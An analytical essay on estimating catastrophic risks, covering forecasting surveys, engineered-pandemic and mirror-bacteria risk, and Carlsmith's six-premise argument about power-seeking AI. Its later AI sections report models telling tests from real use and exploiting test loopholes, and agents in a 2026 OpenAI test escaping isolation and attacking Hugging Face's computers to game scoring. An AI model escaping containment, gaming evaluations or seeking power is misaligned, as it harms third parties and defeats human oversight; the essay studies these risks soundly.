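Most research on forecasting concerns events with a 20% to 80% chance of happening. Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

In the Institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds in the form "1 in so many". The two versions of the question may also have included different examples of other probabilities, so the format might not be the only cause. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among specialists, who already had considered views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker could still change an estimate several-fold or more.

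The organisers may also have influenced the forecasts through *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the highest respectable answer, in which case the material would have lowered some forecasts. The superforecasters' median was far below 5%, so anchoring can't fully explain the forecasts, but nobody ran the tournament without the earlier estimates to measure their effect.

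The participants volunteered, so they were not a random sample. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common among effective altruists. A commenter on the announcement argued that a busy specialist who spends months debating the end of the world with strangers must be unusually open to strange ideas. If so, the specialists who took part probably worried more about these risks than their colleagues did. Surveying specialists at random would reduce this bias, although those who worry about a risk may also be more likely to respond.

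The choice of average also matters. If 90 people put a risk at 0.1% and ten put it at 30%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is 3.1%. The tournament's organisers preferred medians, which a few careless answers can't distort. But a planner who takes the ten seriously can't dismiss them as a minority, because their estimates account for most of the expected deaths.

Karger and colleagues published the full results in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), a report of more than 750 pages. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, released two reviews of the report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later used an AI model to compare the report with the journal version. According to this comparison, some changes might reflect the reviewers' comments, but several major suggestions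 were not adopted, including requests for more statistical measures and tests. The Unjournal added that the reviewers or the model could be mistaken.

The Institute announced further work in 2025, including a panel that will track specialists' forecasts of AI progress, a study of specialists' views on bioweapons, and methods for forecasting low probabilities. The methods for low probabilities matter most for extinction risk. A useful test would ask similar specialists the same question in percentages and in odds, with and without showing them earlier estimates, and measure how much their answers differ.

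## Engineered pandemics, where three methods disagree

An engineered pathogen is one that people have deliberately created or altered. No pandemic has been confirmed to come from one, so there is no base rate. Researchers have instead tried to estimate the risk from a survey, the rate of laboratory accidents and the sizes of past attacks. Their highest estimate of the risk of human extinction is about 12,500 times the lowest.

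### Global catastrophic biological risk

Researchers group engineered pathogens with the worst natural ones under the term *global catastrophic biological risk*. The usual definition, which Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues proposed in 2017, covers natural, accidental and deliberate events that could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" beyond the power of governments and the private sector to control (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition*, 2017).

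The definition sets no minimum death toll. Whether an outbreak qualifies depends partly on the world's vulnerability, since a pathogen that strong health systems could contain might overwhelm weak ones. This makes the term useful for planning but awkward for forecasting, because people would have to agree afterwards on whether anyone could have controlled the outbreak. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires severe damage to civilisation that might threaten its long-term survival. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses a rough figure of 100 million deaths, about 1.2% of the present population.

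### Why engineered pathogens rank higher

Millett and Snyder-Beattie give good reasons to doubt that any disease could kill everyone. It would have to reach remote populations, infect people with rare genetic resistance, and evade detection and treatment. Evolution may also limit the danger, because natural pathogens often face a trade-off between how deadly they are and how well they spread. Each of the worst properties exists in some natural disease, but no known disease combines them all. The concern is that someone could engineer a combination that evolution is unlikely to produce.

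Disease has wiped out species, including a rat species on Christmas Island, and epidemics after European contact killed up to 98% of some Native American peoples. These populations were small, lacked immunity and often faced several new diseases at once, so what happened to them is weak evidence about a worldwide population of billions. Humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk from natural diseases is limited, but it is not evidence about pathogens that nobody could make until recently.

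The ranking of natural and engineered pandemics depends on how bad the outcome is. Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but an engineered one was 40 times as likely to cause extinction. Superforecasters' estimates in a 2022 tournament followed the same pattern. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a summary of the tournament, superforecasters and specialists both ranked biological threats below AI and nuclear war.

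### Three estimates of extinction risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their first estimate from the 2008 survey, whose median answer was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100.

Their second estimate starts with research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. In a 2015 report, the research firm Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk, which doubles the figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this kind, which multiplies it by four. The worldwide chance of such a pandemic is then 0.016% to 0.8% per year. They assumed that each such pandemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity or permanently destroying civilisation.

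The third estimate extends a power law. Earlier research had found an exponent α of about 0.5 for attacks with biological and chemical weapons. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction. They made a similar calculation for wars, with an α of 0.41 and a new war every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars that killed more than 5 billion people.

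| Method | Extinction risk per century | How many times lower than the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 2% (by 2100) | – |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 250 to 12,500 |
| Past attacks | 0.014% | 140 |
| Past wars | 0.005% | 400 |

The survey figure is two to four orders of magnitude above the others. (Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own table gives the survey a range of 0.05% to 2%, but the lower number is for natural pandemics.)

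Most of the gap between the survey and the laboratory estimate comes from the assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that a pandemic causes extinction, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call somewhat arbitrary and excessively conservative. At the top of the range, laboratory research would cause about 0.8 pandemics per century, and each would need a 1 in 40 chance of ending humanity to produce the survey's 2%. At the bottom, it would cause only 0.016 per century, so the extinction risk would stay below 2% even if every one ended humanity. Anyone who believes the survey figure must therefore expect either a high rate of laboratory pandemics or, more plausibly, danger from something else, such as future weapons.

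The estimate from past attacks depends on extending a curve from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that kills billions. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would make the result about nine times lower, and reducing it to 0.4 would make it about nine times higher. The assumed rate of one attack a year also seems too high. It comes from a list of 24 crimes and 42 terrorist incidents that includes hoaxes and threats, and only two of the 66 seem to have killed anyone. The formula treats every attack as having killed at least one person, so counting only the deadly ones would lower the estimate roughly fifteenfold.

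In other respects the two historical methods probably underestimate the risk. Terrorism and war could each separately cause such a disaster, so their probabilities should be added, which gives 0.019% per century. More importantly, both methods assume that the future will resemble the past. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that this leaves out the main source of future risk, technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons. The survey respondents could take such technology into account, though only by guessing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far biotechnology will change the risk by 2100.

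The low estimates alone can't show that the risk is low. Someone who gives the survey figure only a 1% chance of being right must add 0.02 percentage points to the risk, which is more than the whole estimate from past attacks and wars. Argument error in collider safety reports raises the same problem. This calculation doesn't make the survey reliable, however, and most of the resulting total would come from the least rigorous of the three methods.

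### Does the lowest figure justify spending?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that it does. They calculate the cost of saving one year of life as

C/(N × L × R),

where C is the cost of a precaution, N is the expected number of disasters in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the share of the risk that the precaution removes.

Their precaution is to bring health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards for a century, at a cost of about $250 billion. They take L to be 10^16 life-years, roughly what would be lost if humanity could otherwise have survived for another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion. They assume that better health systems would reduce extinction risk by only 1%, since a pathogen that could cause extinction would probably be designed to defeat medicine. Even with the lowest estimate of N, 1.6 in a million, the precaution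 would save 160 million life-years on average, at about $1,600 each. Against biological attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, it would cost at least $250,000 per life-year saved, even though they assume it would prevent 20% of those deaths.

The result depends on counting people who may live more than a million years from now. The table shows how it changes when Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits and costs by 5% a year, which removes nearly all the value of distant generations.

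| Method | Cost per life-year, future people counted fully | Cost per life-year, 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemics | $0.125 | $1,300 |
| Laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Rich countries usually consider up to $100,000 per year of healthy life a reasonable price. After discounting, only the survey estimate meets that standard. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that ordinary healthcare would then be better value on their two lower estimates, but maintain that preventing extinction would still be better value than preventing small attacks. That is true for the smallest attacks but doubtful for attacks that kill tens of thousands, since $16 million per life-year is well above the $250,000 to $2.5 million they calculate for those before discounting.

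They also write that the spending remains worthwhile after discounting if the risk of extinction is above 0.01% per year. Their own figures imply a much lower threshold, about 0.03% per *century*. The estimate from past attacks and wars is just below that, so a modest change in its assumptions would make the spending worthwhile.

The 1% reduction matters as much to the calculation as the probability, and no data support it. If better health systems made no difference against a pathogen designed to defeat them, the $250 billion would buy no protection from extinction. The case for cheaper measures is stronger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend funding more research on the risk before committing large sums. They also point out that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had a support staff of three, who cost less than $1 million a year.

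### Skill, motive and artificial intelligence

Sceptics doubt that many people could carry out an attack. Laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and can't easily learn from written instructions, and very few of those who have it want to start a pandemic. The record of past attacks supports this view. The best-known recent case, the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001, killed five people. A few groups have wanted to destroy humanity, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie judge that no such group has had the capability.

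Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might make the necessary skill less rare. They now do better than experts on some written biology tests, but these don't show whether a beginner could use a model's advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, while the rest had only the internet.

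Of the 77 people who had language models, four (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who did not. The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people finished that even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other results suggest a small benefit. The group with language models did better on four of five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a statistical model that combined the tasks, language models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

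The evidence on tacit knowledge is also mixed. Few people in either group completed the main tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model, perhaps because watching someone work conveys skills that text can't. Yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at one task that experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit skill. Novices outside the study would find the whole process harder, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. But the study used language models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for newer ones.

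The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to turn such evidence into probabilities. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% per year for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

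An epidemic of that size would fall far short of a global catastrophe. If the sizes of such epidemics followed the power law that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for attacks, about 1 in 90 would kill a tenth of humanity. The experts' two figures would then imply a chance of about 0.2% or 1.2% of an epidemic that deadly by 2100. The superforecasters' 0.8% in the 2022 tournament lies between them, but the calculation depends on the yearly risk staying constant and the power law holding for much larger events.

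*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial. The median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would succeed without language models and 27% with them. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

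The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without. That fivefold increase in success would only roughly double their estimate of outbreak risk, to 0.7%. They evidently thought that beginners' laboratory skill was only one of several barriers, which partly supports the sceptics. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* finds a larger effect. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1% if AI gave another 10% of science graduates the necessary skill and also helped them plan an attack. It puts the additional expected deaths at 12,000 a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

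The argument from weak motive becomes less reassuring as more people gain the skill. Suppose one capable person in a million would want to start a pandemic. The chance that at least one person has this motive is 1% among 10,000 capable people and 63% among a million. The real proportion is unknown, and people who train for years in biology may be less likely than others to want to start a pandemic.

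Neither argument applies well to trained professionals. Laboratory accidents need no malicious motive, and government weapons programmes employ people who already have the skill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of confirmed or possible use of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. They found no evidence that any state had tried to build a biological weapon that could threaten human existence, though they worry that deterrence might give a government a reason to try. The sceptics are probably right that lone beginners using the AI of mid-2025 posed only a small danger, but their case is much weaker for accidents and state programmes.

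### Mirror bacteria

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's historical data don't cover one possible future danger, mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules differ from their mirror images, as a left hand differs from a right, and living things generally use only one of the two forms. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that people might eventually create one, and that immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria might fail to recognise it. It could then infect humans, animals and plants and spread through the environment. The scientists urged that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

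Scientific bodies have since issued similar warnings, with different degrees of confidence. United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" but those of individual mirror molecules low. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) calls catastrophic harm plausible and estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away.

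Participants at a Washington workshop in September 2025, which was not meant to reach a consensus, were less certain. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), they pointed to a lack of evidence for assessing the threat. They did not know how immune systems would respond to mirror organisms, or whether the organisms could survive outside a laboratory. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that mirror bacteria would probably be at a disadvantage because they would find fewer nutrients they could use.

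None of these documents binds any government, and experts still disagree about where research should stop. Some at the workshop wanted it to stop well before anyone makes a complete mirror organism, while others thought it was too early to decide on precautions. At a 2026 debate in Geneva, reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow prohibitions instead of a sweeping global framework. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* calls on the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China, because a mirror organism could threaten everyone regardless of who made it.

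An event tree for mirror bacteria would need the probabilities that someone creates them, that they escape and survive, and that they spread faster than people can respond. There are no past cases to base these estimates on. The argument for restraint depends less on a probability than on how little the world would give up. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits in mirror life, because chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without it. Some of the scientists behind the warning had once worked towards creating mirror life, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

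## Artificial intelligence, estimated by breaking an argument into steps

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so there is no base rate. Earlier technologies are a poor substitute because none of them could make and carry out plans. Researchers instead break the argument that AI could be disastrous into steps and estimate the probability of each. The method resembles an event tree for nuclear war, but there are even fewer past events to count.

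*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers by cause. *Misuse* means people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example to help design a pathogen. *Misalignment* means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. If the system were capable enough, people might lose control of it. *Systemic* risks come from the combined effect of many AI systems on society, even if each one works as intended. For example, if people hand over more and more of the economy and government to AI, they might gradually lose influence over their own future. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and traces a different path from hazard to harm for each.

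### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans that take account of what they could gain from more power. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware).

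The worry is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and less interference. An APS system with a goal its developers did not intend would therefore have a reason to gain power and to stop people from correcting it, unlike a damaged nuclear plant, which may release radiation but does not resist cleanup.

The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters how likely the same premises were, and Carlsmith discussed their May 2023 answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

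| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
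| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's figures give 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Carlsmith took the first figure from forecasts of AI progress. He kept the second below certainty because collections of specialised systems might do most useful work without any overall planning. The third reflects how developers build AI. They select systems that behave well in tests but don't directly control or understand the systems' goals, so a system might pass the tests and still seek power later. Tests should reveal many such problems, though, and Carlsmith is unsure how often a system would hide them.

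The fourth figure is fairly high because he expects the least careful developers to take the risk and pressure the others to follow. The fifth is lower because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of a permanent loss of human control. Serious failures could also lead to product recalls, new laws or worldwide bans.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence in AI progress can't fully explain the change, because even if the first two premises were certain, the other four would give only 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later premise or about dangers outside the argument. Evidence that AI is becoming more capable and useful could therefore at most double his original figure, unless it also affected the later premises.

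He warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously. When he assigned low and then high probabilities to every premise, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Too many steps, or too few

Critics say that splitting a claim into many steps makes the final estimate too low, an error they call the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone reluctant to give any step more than 80% will get 26% from six steps and 11% from ten, whatever the subject. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage, they would have proved hard to control, and premise 5 should seem more likely than it does today.

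Carlsmith accepts that both biases are possible. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. This is only weak reassurance because he was already used to the longer version, as he admits. In a forum discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that not breaking a claim into steps has the opposite problem, since it can hide how many things have to happen for the claim to be true.

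The superforecasters' answers are a better test. Their median estimate of the overall probability was 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their medians for the six premises. The fallacy may explain some of that gap, but the product of a group's medians can also differ from the median of its members' products. Suppose three people judge two steps. One gives 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, so multiplying the medians gives 1%, but two of the three people's answers multiply to 9%, which is therefore the group's median for the overall probability.

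Other critics object that the six premises leave out some ways things could go wrong. Carlsmith agrees, and calls the 5% a lower bound even for power-seeking AI. He would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit the premises, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. The estimate also excludes misuse and gradual loss of influence. For example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the world's eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040, which could happen without any AI system seeking power.

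A single premise can also combine several ways to avoid catastrophe. Premise 5 uses one number to account for everything that might prevent AI systems from disempowering humanity. Suppose that to succeed, the systems would have to avoid detection, keep control of enough computers and energy, and defeat a coordinated human response. A figure of 40% for premise 5 then implies about 74% for each step, if all three are equally likely. Someone who estimated each step separately at 50% would get 12.5% for the premise, which would cut the overall estimate from 5% to 1.6%.

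No choice of steps avoids both problems, so the product of the probabilities is less reliable than a comparison between people who used the same steps. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their combined probability for the last three was about 50 times lower than his, and the largest difference was over whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a permanent loss of control. They share much of his view of the technology but expect people to contain the damage.

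The disagreement on premise 6 is partly ethical, because it depends on whether a future run by AI systems could be good. Carlsmith gives this as one reason for not deferring to the superforecasters. He also found their written arguments unpersuasive and their record on long-range questions unproven, though he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view. The superforecasters gave a higher figure for the longer period to 2200, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI if AI reaches general intelligence by 2070.

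### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys ask for the final probability directly, without breaking the argument into steps. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers 2,778 researchers who answered in 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

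AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median had doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only to 18.3%, which suggests a smaller change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift can move the median straight from one round number to the next. Of the researchers, 51% gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

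AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people to take the survey, and only about 10% replied. About 760 researchers therefore gave an estimate of at least 10%, and nobody knows how those who didn't reply would have answered. AI Impacts also thinks the survey underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these conferences.

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Its *FAQ* reports that the three versions of the extinction question had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. The general question had a median of 5%, while the version limited to loss of control had a median of 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so describing a specific danger seems to have raised the answers.

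The wording of the question matters much more for dates. In the 2024 answers, the researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance that every occupation could be automated until 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that knowing about AI systems doesn't give researchers a track record in forecasting them.

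Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction promotes the idea. A separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, described in Portfolio, gives this criticism some support. In answer to an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about another problem with AI.

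Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost, so the result is weak evidence about events that would kill 830 million people.

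Some of the highest estimates come from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

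These people know the newest systems well, but those who speak out are not a random sample. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Selection can have a very large effect on the answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question that AI Impacts used, the mean answer was 50.5%.

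### Which premise the new evidence affects

Carlsmith wrote before ChatGPT existed, and the evidence for his first two premises is now much stronger. Forecasters underestimated progress on several tests of AI ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found rapid gains in mathematics, science and programming. It also found that leading systems still failed at some simple tasks and did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control. According to the Los Angeles Times, companies have begun to use AI agents, which act on a user's behalf over many steps, to approach suppliers and negotiate contracts. This makes it harder to argue that companies have little commercial incentive to build systems that plan.

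Evidence on the third premise is more worrying. The safety report found that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. If a system behaves well only when it detects a test, good test results are weaker evidence that it is safe to release.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and get around it. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a *Bloomberg* article, the researchers running the test did not know about this, and other AI developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

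These incidents support premise 3, because capable developers had built useful systems that broke out of their limits. They are weaker evidence for premise 4. The damage was far below $1 trillion, the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and the agents seem to have been pursuing a better result on that test rather than lasting power. Still, they gained access to other people's computers as a means to an unrelated goal, which is a small example of the behaviour Carlsmith feared.

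How the incidents affect premise 5 depends on how people respond to them. Carlsmith expected minor failures to come first and thought they might prompt people to correct the problem. After the incidents, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic supported slowing development. Irving considered this too little, since either company could stop without waiting for the other. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

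The incidents could therefore change the individual steps with little change to the total. Suppose they raise premise 3 from 40% to 60% and premise 4 from 65% to 80%, but a strong response cuts premise 5 from 40% to 20%. With Carlsmith's other figures, the product is 4.7%, slightly less than before. Without the stronger response, premise 5 would stay at 40% and the product would be 9.5%.

Researchers also dispute the theory behind premise 4. Some have tried to prove mathematically that most goals would give an AI system a reason to seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems don't establish this. In his report, Carlsmith presents the idea informally and tries not to rely on models of systems that maximise a single measure of success, so his argument could hold even if the theorems fail. But it would then depend more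 on analogy and on incidents like those of 2026.

### Rapid self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. Rapid self-improvement of this kind would make premise 5 of Carlsmith's argument more likely, because people would have less time to notice and correct failures, but the argument doesn't require it.

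In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will quickly and greatly surpass human intelligence. He argues that ideas become harder to find as a field advances. For example, it took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of components on a computer chip at a steady rate. He adds that the slowest part of the work can hold up progress, and that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains at tasks such as chess.

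The usual reply is that better AI would also do more of the research. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over some 20 doublings, so each doubling needed about 15% more effort than the last. If each doubling also increased the available effort by 15%, the pace would stay the same, and a larger increase would speed it up. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out acceleration. The reply is weaker against the point about bottlenecks, because more automated researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for the same experiments or computers.

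Some AI systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at finding further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example, but cautions that such results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration. The possibility of such an acceleration is no longer a fringe topic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as academia. Thorstad gives good reasons not to assume an explosion, but his arguments don't undermine most of Carlsmith's case.

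### From loss of control to extinction

Humanity could lose power permanently without dying out. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases. For each route, they could neither show that AI could cause extinction nor rule it out. They found pathogens and greenhouse gases more plausible than nuclear war.

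They concluded that causing human extinction would be extremely hard, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world. An AI system would need the aim of killing everyone, control over physical equipment, the ability to keep running without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people to avoid detection.

Researchers can examine only the methods they can think of, and a more capable system might find others or combine several. That possibility can't be tested, and it could be raised equally against any reassuring study. The RAND findings are a reason to consider extinction much less likely than loss of control. They have less bearing on Carlsmith's 5%, which includes futures in which people survive without power.

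### Whether such numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of these estimates altogether in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government can trust a probability if it comes from a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. AI catastrophe has neither, unlike asteroid impacts, which have both. Its estimated probability therefore rests on personal judgement, and nobody can check a forecaster's skill at predicting an event that happens at most once. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk.

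Carlsmith replies that decisions about the future express bets on it even when nobody states a probability. Words such as "significant risk" can also hide disagreement that numbers would make visible. These are good reasons to use numbers in an argument, but they don't make the numbers accurate enough to set policy. Estimates that move between 1% and 10% with their author's mood can't justify a rule that takes effect at 5% but not at 4%. They are more useful for showing that the author thinks the risk isn't negligible, and which of his beliefs would have to change for him to think it was.

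### Methods from other industries

Industries that handle dangerous technology have long assessed the risk of rare accidents. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from fields such as finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and suggested how AI companies could use them.

One of these, *cross-impact analysis*, addresses a weakness in Carlsmith's method. Experts estimate how likely each event is and how much it would change the likelihood of the others if it happened. For example, if a damaging AI failure would make governments stricter, the analysis can include that effect. The *Delphi technique* collects experts' forecasts over several rounds; the study of 24 AI risks used three.

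Other techniques focus on precautions. A *bow tie analysis* puts a dangerous event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. If the event is an AI system escaping its test environment, controls on the left might include limits on its internet access, and controls on the right might include a way to shut it down quickly. The diagram shows where only one control stands between a cause and a disaster, and nobody has to estimate how likely the disaster is.

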